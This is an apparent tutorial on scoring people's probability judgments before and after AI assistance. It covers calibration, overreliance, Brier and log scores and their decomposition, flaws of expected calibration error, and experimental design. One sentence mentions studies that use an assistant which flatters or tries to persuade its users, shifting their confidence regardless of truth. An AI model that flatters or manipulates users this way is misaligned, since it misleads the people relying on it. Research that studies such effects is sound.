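# Scoring people's probability judgments before and after AI assistance

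## Why the accuracy of answers is not enough

People who use an AI assistant end up with an answer and some degree of certainty about it. Researchers can study how the assistance affected both by asking people for probabilities before and after they receive it, and comparing the two sets with the facts.

Suppose a person answers ten questions alone, gets six right, and puts the chance of being right at 60% on average. The person then answers the same questions with an assistant and again gets six right, but average confidence rises to 90%. The person now expects about nine of the answers to be right, although four are still wrong. Counting only right answers would not show this change, because the score is the same both times.

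People's confidence matters because they use it to decide what to do next. Someone who is surer tends to check less, stake more and ask for fewer second opinions. In *Thinking without knowing*, Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023) found that confidence beyond what blackjack players' knowledge justified led them to place larger bets and make less use of hints that would have improved their play. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) give a more everyday example, in which a person wakes with a scratchy throat, decides it is probably a cold because one is going around, and doesn't call the doctor.

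### Probability judgments, calibration and discrimination

A probability judgment is a number from 0 to 100% that states how likely a person thinks something is to be true, as in "I'm 70% sure that absinthe is a liqueur". *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of earlier research, uses absinthe to illustrate different ways of asking for one. An experimenter can ask what absinthe is, and then how likely the answer is to be right. This gives own-answer confidence, the probability a person attaches to the answer they chose. Or the experimenter can supply a statement, such as "absinthe is a precious stone", and ask how likely it is to be true. This gives a fixed-statement probability. The difference matters when an assistant is involved because the person may change their answer after getting help. Their two own-answer figures would then refer to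 different answers, while the two fixed-statement probabilities would still refer to the same statement.

A single probability judgment is hard to fault. If someone gives a statement 70% and it turns out to be false, it may have been one of the three in ten expected to be false. But if someone gives 70% to 10,000 statements and only 25 are true, the judgments lack what Lichtenstein and colleagues call calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the statements to which a well-calibrated person gives 80%, about 80% are true. If only 70% are true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are, underconfident. Measuring calibration takes many judgments. The ten questions in the opening example are too few, since a perfectly calibrated person who says 60% ten times will often get five or seven right.

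Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what is true than to what is false. People can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would never help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Someone who gives 90% to each of their right answers and 80% to each of their wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the answers they give 80% are always wrong.

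Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make the same distinction, using the terms "sensitivity" and "bias", and warn that researchers often conflate the two when they interpret data. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because Fleming and Lau list "reliability" among the names for discrimination, whereas meteorologists and the literature on scoring rules use it for calibration. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to machines, asking both whether answers a model gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time and whether the model is more confident when it is right.

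Overconfidence here means average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when the difference is positive. The person in the opening example went from none to 30 percentage points. Hong and colleagues note that psychologists also use the word for believing that one does better than other people and for being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The measure here compares how well people think they did with how well they did. Because it is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose someone says 100% for answers that are right half the time, and 50% for an equal number of answers that are always right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 75%, so their overconfidence is zero even though their calibration is very poor.

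### Overreliance

Overreliance means following AI advice more than one should, given how good it is compared with one's own judgment. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

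Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, defines it as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These cases are easy to count, but the definition treats some sensible behavior as over-reliance. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten, the user alone is right six times in ten, and the user cannot tell which advice is wrong. The sensible policy is to follow the assistant every time, even though the user will then accept wrong advice one time in ten.

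*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines users as over-reliant when they trust an AI that performs worse than they would alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two failings that a count of accepted errors combines, which are following the AI too often overall and failing to tell when the AI's judgment is better than one's own. A user could follow the AI as often as they should and still do so on the wrong occasions.

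Overconfidence and overreliance can occur separately. In the ten-question case, the assistant may have agreed with everything the person had already written. An experimenter who looks for changed answers would then find no reliance, even though overconfidence rose by 30 points. A user in a hurry may also rely on an assistant without being overconfident, by copying an answer they think has at most a 50% chance of being right.

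### Four things an assistant can change

The most visible effect of AI assistance is a changed answer. For example, a person who thought absinthe was a precious stone might ask an assistant and write "liqueur" instead. Studies that report only accuracy, or only whether people accepted a suggestion, measure this change in answers.

An assistant can also change how confident someone is in an answer without changing the answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) criticize much earlier work for recording only discrete outcomes, such as acceptance or rejection, and missing people who reach the same decision with more or less conviction. They measure both "belief switch" (whether someone abandons their initial position) and "belief shift" (how far someone's conviction moves toward or away from the AI's position). For example, someone who goes from 60%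 to 90% confidence that a statement is true has a belief shift but no belief switch.

AI assistance can also change how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. The first two effects do not determine this one. A 30-point rise in confidence could make a person's judgment better or worse, depending on which answers they became surer of and how often those answers were right.

Finally, the number of right answers can hide a change in people's willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, argue that judgment includes deciding whether one knows enough to answer, as well as choosing an answer. Suppose our person, working alone, had answered six questions correctly and left four blank, and with the assistant answered all ten but got the extra four wrong. The person gets six right both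 times, but makes four errors with the assistant and none alone. A test that requires an answer to every question cannot detect this change, although a person who is free to state a low probability can still express some of the same doubt.

### When greater confidence is justified

Good advice ought to make people surer, so a rise in confidence is not in itself a fault. If the assistant had lifted the person from six right answers to nine, 90% would have been the right level of confidence, and someone who stayed at 60% would have been underconfident by 30 points. Underconfidence can also do harm. *Reliance Drills* gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI-generated diagnosis, with potentially fatal results for the patient. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that, because following AI advice is usually rational, researchers running experiments cannot easily tell from deference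 alone whether people were careless or were dividing the work sensibly.

We also need to check whether confidence rose more than accuracy did. If an assistant raises someone's correct answers from six to seven out of ten and their average confidence from 60% to 90%, it has improved the answers but also created 20 points of overconfidence. Their initial confidence matters too. Someone who gets six right with an average confidence of 40% is underconfident, and an assistant that raises their confidence to 60% has helped them even if no answer changes.

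Confidence in an answer should rise when a knowledgeable adviser independently agrees with it and fall when the adviser disagrees. Suppose the person keeps all ten original answers but moves to 80% on the five that the assistant supported, four of which are right, and to 40% on the five that it disputed, two of which are right. The number of right answers is still six and average confidence is still 60%, but the person now has a much better idea of which answers to double-check. Discrimination has improved and calibration has not suffered. Over a long enough run of questions, however, a rise in average confidence cannot be justified without a rise in the number of right answers.

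Suppose also that after the assistance the person gives 100% to each of the six right answers and 75% to each of the four wrong ones. The average is 90%, so overconfidence is 30 points, the same as if every answer had got 90%. But this person can tell right answers from wrong ones, unlike someone who says 90% to everything. We can't tell from the averages which change is worse, or whether either person is worse off than before. To find out, we need to score each probability against the outcome. A proper scoring rule does this so that people expect their best score when they report what they really believe.

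### Where the method comes from

Weather forecasters were the first to need such a rule. Lichtenstein and colleagues recount that in 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed attaching a number to every forecast to show how much weight the forecaster gave it. His scale included 5 for "almost certain to be verified" and 3 for "doubtful".

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described a problem with grading forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Under the existing schemes, a forecaster could get a better grade by "hedging", that is, by forecasting something other than what he thought would happen. Brier proposed a score for probabilities that would give forecasters no reason to hedge. Under this score, he wrote, a forecaster who gives only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".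 He illustrated the score with ten forecasts of rain or no rain.

Meteorologists also ran a test very similar to the before-and-after test in the winter of 1972–73. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, had fifteen experienced forecasters in Montana and Seattle give a probability of rain after looking at all their usual information except a computer-generated forecast. The forecasters then looked at the computer forecast and gave their probability again. Murphy and Winkler scored both sets. Because the computer forecast always came last, they could reasonably attribute any change in the probabilities to it.

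Psychologists came to the subject separately. In a 1957 experiment, Joe Adams showed people words very briefly under gradually brighter light and asked how confident they were of what they had read. He told them to express their confidence as the percentage of answers at that level that should turn out right, which is the definition of calibration. Oskamp, another early psychologist, had clinicians diagnose a single patient in stages, giving them more of the case history each time and asking how confident they were, which showed whether confidence and accuracy rose together. The field grew slowly, but by the mid-1970s there was enough work for Lichtenstein and colleagues to review. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) brought that review up to 1980.

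Research on reliance grew instead out of the study of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the now standard contrast between "misuse" (relying on a machine too much) and "disuse" (relying on it too little) to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Studies of AI advice draw on all three lines of work, though not always at once, and many measure reliance or confidence without collecting probability judgments.

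### Kinds of evidence

Some experiments show people an AI's answer, with an explanation or a statement of how sure the AI is, and ask how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares these estimates with the model's internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's estimates match the model's actual accuracy and how well the model's confidence matches it.

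Decision experiments require an answer and record it along with a confidence rating. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation, with accuracy and confidence recorded at each stage. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged claims before and after AI advice and rated themselves unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Ratings like these can show that confidence changed while accuracy did not, but they cannot establish calibration because nobody can say whether "very sure" should mean being right 80% of the time or 95%.

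Experiments that collect probabilities avoid that problem. Researchers can score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule and, in some designs, compare them with what an ideal user would have concluded from the same information. People may also feel they have learned something when the AI has only helped them, so some experiments test them without the AI after a period of using it. Other experiments use an assistant that flatters its users or tries to persuade them, which can affect their confidence regardless of whether they are right.

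## Proper scoring rules and what a change in score means

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. A person's before score is the average of that number over the judgments they made alone, and their after score is the average over those they made with help. Comparing the two scores is only worthwhile if people stated what they believed both times, so the rule should give them no reason to state anything else.

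### The Brier score

The Brier score for one judgment is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives a statement a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is false. The best score is 0, the worst is 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score. His ten forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 1 scale, a forecaster who had said 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.21.

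The proof that the score is proper is short. Suppose a person believes that a statement has probability p of being true, but reports r. With probability p the statement is true and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the penalty is r². The person therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The report does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the person expects the best score only by reporting exactly what they believe. A score with this property is called "strictly proper".

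Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 from saying 70%, but only 0.30 from saying 100%. Scoring people this way would encourage them to exaggerate, and researchers could not tell the exaggeration from real overconfidence.

The proof assumes that the person cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. If the forecaster gets a kickback from the hall, he has an incentive to overstate the chance of rain, and an ordinary scoring rule does not remove that incentive. A participant who wants to look knowledgeable has a similar incentive to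 misreport, which is partly why experimenters sometimes pay people by their scores.

### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what turned out to be true. It is also strictly proper. If a person believes an event has probability p but reports r, their expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is lowest only when r = p.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. Someone who gives 90% to a false statement gets a penalty of 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the log score. Going from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier penalty, which is already 0.98, but raises the log penalty from 4.61 to 6.91. At 100% the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite, so a single wrong answer given with certainty makes a person's average log score infinite. Researchers who use the log score usually have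 to cap the probabilities, at 99% for example, and the choice of cap affects the results.

While designing an app for practising probability judgments, Greenberg (2018, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*) ran into a problem with scoring rules that put no limit on the penalty. Users may be unable to recover from one very bad prediction, and comparisons between users may depend on their one or two worst answers. But if someone is going to act on their certainty, one may want a measure that penalises a wrong answer much more at 99.9% than at 90%.

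### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Sort a person's N judgments by the probability they stated. For each level, let f be the stated probability, n the number of times the person used it, and o the share of those statements that were true. Let b be the base rate, the share of all the statements that were true. Then

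Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where, summing over the levels,

- reliability = Σ (n/N)(f − o)²
- resolution = Σ (n/N)(o − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Reliability, despite its name, measures error, and it is zero when the person is perfectly calibrated. Resolution is high when statements the person gave different probabilities turned out true at different rates. It is subtracted from the penalty because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the statements split between true and false, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half are true.

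Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same three numbers. The method replaces each probability the person stated with the frequency at which those statements were true, so every "90%" becomes "60%" if 60% of those statements were true. Reliability is how much this correction would improve the score. Resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts do than a constant forecast of the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast.

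Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts shows why it helps to separate calibration from resolution. When the forecasters gave a chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when they gave 80% or more, it rained half the time. Their forecasts had resolution because they could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their high probabilities were much too high. Anyone who knew their record could have corrected the numbers. That kind of correction could not have given resolution to a forecaster who said 30% every day.

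Overconfidence in a small share of forecasts can cancel out the benefit of accurate forecasts elsewhere. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster for an event whose true probability is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 100% when the true probability is 55%. Reliability is then about 0.034 and resolution about 0.029, so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who knows nothing about the individual cases and always says 30%.

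Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score, including the log score, divides into three terms with the same meanings as those of the Brier score, although the sizes of the terms differ between scoring rules.

### Scoring the ten questions

In the ten-question case, suppose for simplicity that the person gave every answer 60% when working alone and 90% with the assistant, and got six right each time. At 60%, each right answer scores 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, for an average of 0.24. At 90%, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. The change of +0.09 comes entirely from the reliability term, since (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The person is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the share of right answers is the same.

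The table compares this with the other things that might have happened after the assistant's help.

| Judgments | Right | Overconfidence (points) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: 60% on all ten | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 90% on all ten | 6 | 30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| 100% on the right answers, 75% on the wrong ones | 6 | 30 | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
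| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.587 |
| 80% on all ten | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 95% on all ten | 8 | 15 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
| 97% on all ten | 8 | 17 | 0.0289 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.726 |

The second and third rows show that good discrimination can outweigh very poor calibration. The person who gives 100% to the right answers and 75% to the wrong ones scores 0.225, better than the 0.24 they scored alone. Their calibration is worse than that of the person who says 90% to everything, but their perfect discrimination more than makes up for it. In the fourth row, the score improves by 0.04 because the person has learned which answers to doubt.

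The last three rows show how an improved score can hide inflated confidence. When the person gets eight of the ten answers right and claims 95% for each, the score improves from 0.24 to 0.1825. Claiming 80% would have scored 0.16, so overconfidence made the score 0.0225 worse. The total score alone can't be used to detect this, because even claiming 100% for all ten answers would have scored 0.20, still better than 0.24.

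At 97% confidence, the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.189, while the log score worsens from 0.673 to 0.726. Both scores improve with the extra right answers and worsen with the extra confidence, but they weight these effects differently. Under the Brier score, uncertainty falls by 0.08, which outweighs the 0.029 of added reliability error. Under the log score, uncertainty falls by 0.173, but reliability error rises by 0.225. Neither result is wrong. Whether two more right answers justify habitual near-certainty depends on how much harm confident errors do, and a study that reports only one score makes that judgment for its readers.

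The parts of the Brier score don't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. Reliability squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so someone who gets 80% of answers right has a reliability of 0.0225 and a Brier score of 0.1825 whether they claim 65% or 95% confidence. Signed overconfidence shows the direction of the error and is negative when people are underconfident. It can't replace reliability, because opposite errors cancel in it. A before-and-after test should therefore report the change in the total score, in each of its parts and in signed overconfidence.

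Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, split the score for a similar reason. They compared five ways of organizing copies of one language model to forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. They argued that two arrangements could get the same Brier score even if one was overconfident but discriminated well and the other was underconfident and discriminated poorly. They predicted, for example, that letting the copies criticize one another would make their forecasts better calibrated but less discriminating. Three of their five predictions about the parts of the score had the right direction, but the differences between pairs of arrangements were not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

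The parts of the Brier score are also harder to estimate than the total. If every judgment has its own probability (61%, 62%, 63% and so on), each level contains one statement, which is either true or false, so the observed frequency is always 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, whatever the person knows. Grouping nearby probabilities into bins avoids this, but the parts may then not add up exactly to the total. In the simulations in Siegert's 2013 paper, with 250 forecasts at only six probability levels, the usual formulas still overestimated both reliability and resolution by about a tenth on average. A correction he tested removed most of this bias. An assistant could make both terms appear to rise merely by leading people to use a wider variety of numbers.

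### Why calibration error alone misleads

Many studies of AI systems, and some studies of people, report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of a proper score. To compute it, researchers sort judgments into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. ECE is easy to understand, since a value of 0.30 means that confidence is typically 30 percentage points away from accuracy, but it measures only calibration.

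The simplest way to get an ECE of zero is to state the base rate every time, like the forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, makes the same point about a model that ignores its input and always outputs the base rates, though it adds that a very high ECE still signals a problem. An experimenter who relied on ECE would miss two differences in the table. ECE is zero both for the person working alone and for the person who learned which answers to doubt, and it is 0.30 both for the person who says 90% to everything and for the one who tells right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

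ECE can also give people a reason not to report what they believe. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each event, where the probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them, each number occurs only once and is at least a third away from the outcome, so ECE without bins is at least 0.33. Someone who says 50% for every one of these events gets an ECE close to zero. They prove that, under the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing all of one's forecasts with their average never makes the error larger. They also construct a measure that doesn't give forecasters an incentive to misreport.

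A third problem is that tiny changes in probability can produce large changes in ECE. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses an example with two cases, one always true and the other always false. Someone who says 50% to both has an ECE of zero. If they move to 51% for the true one and 49% for the false one, their judgments improve slightly and their Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.24. But their ECE jumps to 0.49, unless the two numbers fall in the same bin, in which case it stays at zero. In a before-and-after test, a change in ECE like this could come entirely from where the experimenter set the bin edges.

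Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a real case in which predictions had a lower calibration error but were much worse overall. Earlier researchers had adjusted the probabilities from several image classifiers by sorting them into bins and replacing each with the frequency observed in its bin. One form of this adjustment scored best on a version of ECE among the methods they tried. Resin scored the same predictions with the Brier score and its parts. On images in ten categories, the adjustment cut the calibration term by about six-sevenths, but the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a harder set with a hundred categories, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. The adjustment replaced different probabilities with the same value, which removed much of the classifiers' ability to distinguish between images.

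### Fixed statements and chosen answers

For a fixed-statement probability, the uncertainty term cannot change, because the same statements are true before and after the assistance and so the base rate is the same. Any change in the Brier score is therefore the change in reliability minus the change in resolution. For own-answer confidence, the statement being judged is "my answer is right", so the base rate is the person's own accuracy. If the assistance changes accuracy, it changes the uncertainty term too.

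On questions with two options, scoring people's own answers gives the same total as scoring fixed statements, but the total breaks down differently. Someone who is 60% sure of a wrong answer has given 40% to the right one, and the squared error is 0.36 either way. Suppose the ten questions are statements to mark true or false, five of each kind. The person alone gets three of each kind right at 60% confidence, and with the assistant gets four of each kind right at 95%. The score improves from 0.24 to 0.1825. When own answers are scored, uncertainty falls by 0.08 and reliability error rises by 0.0225. When fixed statements are scored, uncertainty stays at 0.25 and resolution rises by 0.08, from 0.01 to 0.09. Resolution in the own-answer scores is zero both times, so someone who read only that figure would conclude that the assistant had not improved the person's ability to tell true from false.

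With more than two options, the own-answer total can get worse even when accuracy improves. Suppose a person answering four-option questions gets 30% right and says 30%, and after assistance gets 50% right and says 50%. Calibration is perfect both times, but the Brier score has worsened from 0.21 to 0.25, because whether an answer is right is harder to predict at 50% accuracy than at 30%. Someone who deliberately chose wrong answers and gave each 0% would get a perfect score. The rule is proper for the confidence people report in an answer, but it doesn't reward them for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for a probability for every option and adding up the squared errors, as Brier's original formula does, or by asking for the probability that a fixed statement is true.

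Own-answer scores also make it hard to compare people who differ in accuracy. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, so its maximum is 0.24 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for someone who is right 90% of the time. If a person's resolution falls from 0.12 to 0.08 as their accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, they may have become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or the fall may only reflect that there are fewer wrong answers to pick out.

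### Crediting an adviser with the change

Judging an adviser by the change in someone's score has a precedent in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to run such a market even with very few traders. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) observes that scoring rules elicit good estimates from individuals and betting markets elicit them from groups, and he presents "market scoring rules" as a combination of the two.

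The market starts with a public forecast, and anyone may change it. When the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the forecast they left minus the score of the forecast they found. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 60% to 90%. Under the Brier score, if the event happens, the penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and the trader gains 0.15. If it does not happen, the penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.81 and the trader loses 0.45. The trader breaks even on average when the true probability is 75%, halfway between the two forecasts. Likewise, an assistant that raises people's confidence in a set of statements from 60% to 90% improves their score only if more than 75% of those statements are true.

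A trader has no control over the previous forecast, so the difference in scores is proper if the score itself is. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, state that traders do best by moving the forecast to what they believe if each trades only once, has enough money to cover any loss, and cares only about expected winnings.

In a before-and-after test, the adviser is credited with the fall in the Brier score from the person's unaided probability to their aided one. But the person chooses the aided probability, so the credit belongs jointly to the advice and to how the person used it. Suppose someone starts at 60% on statements of which 75% are true, and an assistant correctly tells them 75%. Adopting that figure would improve their Brier score from 0.21 to 0.1875. If they go up to 95% instead, their score worsens to 0.2275. Scoring the assistant's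 own probabilities alongside the person's would show that the advice was good and that the person read too much into it.

The credit also depends on what the person already knew. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 2% chance of happening and several people each have a clue that is right 80% of the time. The third person to report can expect to improve the forecast most, even though the clues are equally good, so someone who expects to be first has a reason to wait. Similarly, the credit an assistant earns with one group of users may not carry over to users who start from different beliefs. The forecasters in Montana and Seattle saw the computer's forecast after everything else, so the change in their scores measured what it added to their other information. That may have been much less than how useful the forecast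 was alone.

### What more information should do

Using information correctly never worsens a person's expected score. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) state this as a theorem in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. Let Y be the outcome, X what a person knows at first and Z what they then learn. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, reporting the probability of Y given both X and Z has an expected score at least as good as reporting the probability of Y given X alone. The two expected scores are equal only if learning Z never changes the probability.

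The theorem follows from propriety. Once the person knows both X and Z, the updated probability is the correct one, and the old probability is another report they could have made. A proper score makes the correct probability the best report in every such situation, so it is also the best on average. For the Brier score, the formula from the proof of propriety shows that if p is the updated probability and r the old one, reporting r instead of p increases the expected penalty by (r − p)². The expected improvement is therefore the average of the person's squared revisions.

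This makes it possible to check whether people moved too far. The person who went from 60% to 80% on five answers and to 40% on the other five revised each probability by 20 points. The expected improvement is 0.2² = 0.04, which matches the table. The person who went from 60% to 90% on all ten revised each probability by 30 points, so the expected improvement is 0.3² = 0.09, but their score got worse by 0.09.

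The theorem has several assumptions, and real people may violate any of them:

- The person's probabilities must be correct given what they know, which includes a correct view of how often the adviser is right.
- They must still have their earlier information when they use the new information.
- The outcome has to be the same before and after. This holds for fixed statements, but not for "my answer is right" when the answer can change.
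- The result is about an average over everything that might have happened. Good evidence sometimes points the wrong way, and on ten questions that could easily be enough to worsen the score.

If scores on fixed statements get worse over enough questions to rule out bad luck, then people have not used their information correctly. This can happen even when the advice is informative. Suppose a person has no idea whether each of a long list of statements is true, and says 50% for all of them, for a score of 0.25. An adviser then gives an opinion on each statement, and is right 60% of the time, equally often on true statements and on false ones. Someone who knew the adviser's record would move to 60% or 40%, and their average score would improve to 0.24. Someone who believed that the adviser was right 95% of the time would move to 95% or 5%, and their average score would worsen to 0.3625.

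Separating the score into reliability and resolution helps to show what went wrong. Bröcker proved that a forecast containing all the information in another never has lower resolution, however badly calibrated it is, although poor reliability can still make its total score worse. In the example of the overrated adviser, resolution rises from 0 to 0.01 while reliability worsens by 0.1225, so the person gained information from the adviser but placed too much confidence in it. If resolution on a fixed set of statements falls by more than chance would explain, the aided probabilities have lost information that the unaided ones contained. This could happen if people abandoned their sound judgments in favour of an assistant that knew less than they did.

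## Designing a before-and-after test

If people's Brier scores get worse after they use an assistant, the cause may be the assistant, but it may also be harder questions, tiredness or a payment rule that participants misunderstood. A good design rules out as many of these other explanations as it can.

### The protocol

A full test has six steps:

1. Choose statements whose truth the experimenter knows or will soon learn.
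2. Divide the participants at random into an assisted group and a control group.
3. Ask everyone, working alone, how likely each statement is to be true.
4. Let the assisted group use the AI. Give the control group the same amount of time to think again or to search the web.
5. Ask everyone for the probabilities again.
6. Score both sets, take each person's after score minus their before score, and subtract the control group's average change from the assisted group's.

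Suppose the assisted group's score worsens by 0.09 and the control group's by 0.03, perhaps because people grow surer on a second look. The assistant is then estimated to have worsened scores by 0.06. If the control group only thought again, this estimates the effect of AI help beyond that of a second look. If they searched the web, it estimates the effect of using AI instead of web search, which is often the more practical comparison because people would probably have searched otherwise. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the results, so the experimenter has to remove it to keep the control group from getting AI help too.

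The first step rules out many of the things people ask assistants about. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices or ethical judgments, which have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Even factual questions need care. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, showed 300 people pictures of white blood cells and asked how likely each was to be a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They used the unanimous classification of three specialists as the correct answer. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked whether people in photographs were over 21. They knew only the year of each photograph, so they left out anyone who might have been 20, 21 or 22. They also ran two pilots with 100 people each to find faces that would draw answers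 across the whole scale. Questions about the near future avoid the risk that participants or the assistant have already seen the answers.

The assistant should be wrong in the test about as often as it is in ordinary use. If an experimenter makes half of its answers wrong to see how people handle errors, someone who has learned that the assistant is right 90% of the time, and trusts it accordingly, will look overconfident by 40 percentage points.

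### Same questions, matched questions or separate groups

Experimenters ask each person the same questions before and after assistance. This keeps the difficulty constant and shows how each person's probability for each statement changed. The main weakness is anchoring. Someone who has just written down 60% may stay close to it, out of habit or a wish to look consistent, and the test will then understate the assistant's effect on people who haven't already committed to an answer. The first report could also have the opposite effect, by making people think harder before they see the AI's answer. A control group does not solve this, because people in it have no AI advice to resist. Experimenters can check for it by adding a group that gives probabilities only after assistance. If that group's answers differ from those of the other assisted group, giving a first report affected the later answers.

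Asking different but equally hard questions before and after avoids anchoring, but equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, and people may improve with practice or get tired. Swapping the two sets of questions for half of the participants balances any difference in difficulty. Hegeman and colleagues drew new pictures for each person and each phase, keeping the mix of easy and hard cells the same and making half of them blasts. Participants judged 100 cells with feedback on the right answers, then 100 with the AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and finally took a test with neither feedback nor predictions. Three groups saw the same AI's predictions in different forms. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in every group, with no evidence of a difference between them. With only one group, it would have been easy to credit the rise to the form of the predictions. The rise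 may have come from practice, the feedback, or the bonus, which depended only on the final test.

To deal with fatigue, Caplin and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant in the second, third, fifth and eighth of eight blocks of questions. The average position of these blocks is 4.5, the same as for the blocks without AI, so a steady decline in attention would affect both equally. Another group never had the AI.

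In the third design, one group answers alone and another answers with the assistant. Nobody answers twice, so anchoring and practice don't affect the results. But people's knowledge and confidence vary a great deal, so comparing two separate groups requires many more participants. The design also can't show who changed their mind. An average confidence of 75% in both groups could mean that the assistant had no effect, or that it made half of its users surer and the other half less sure.

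### Getting honest probabilities

Paying people in proportion to a proper score may not be enough to make them report honestly. Suppose someone believes that a statement is 80% likely to be true, and the payment is $8 times one minus the squared error. Reporting 80% pays $7.68 if the statement is true and $2.88 if it is false. Reporting 70% pays $7.28 if it is true and $4.08 if it is false. The honest report pays 8 cents more on average, but a cautious person may prefer to report 70% because the two payments are closer together.

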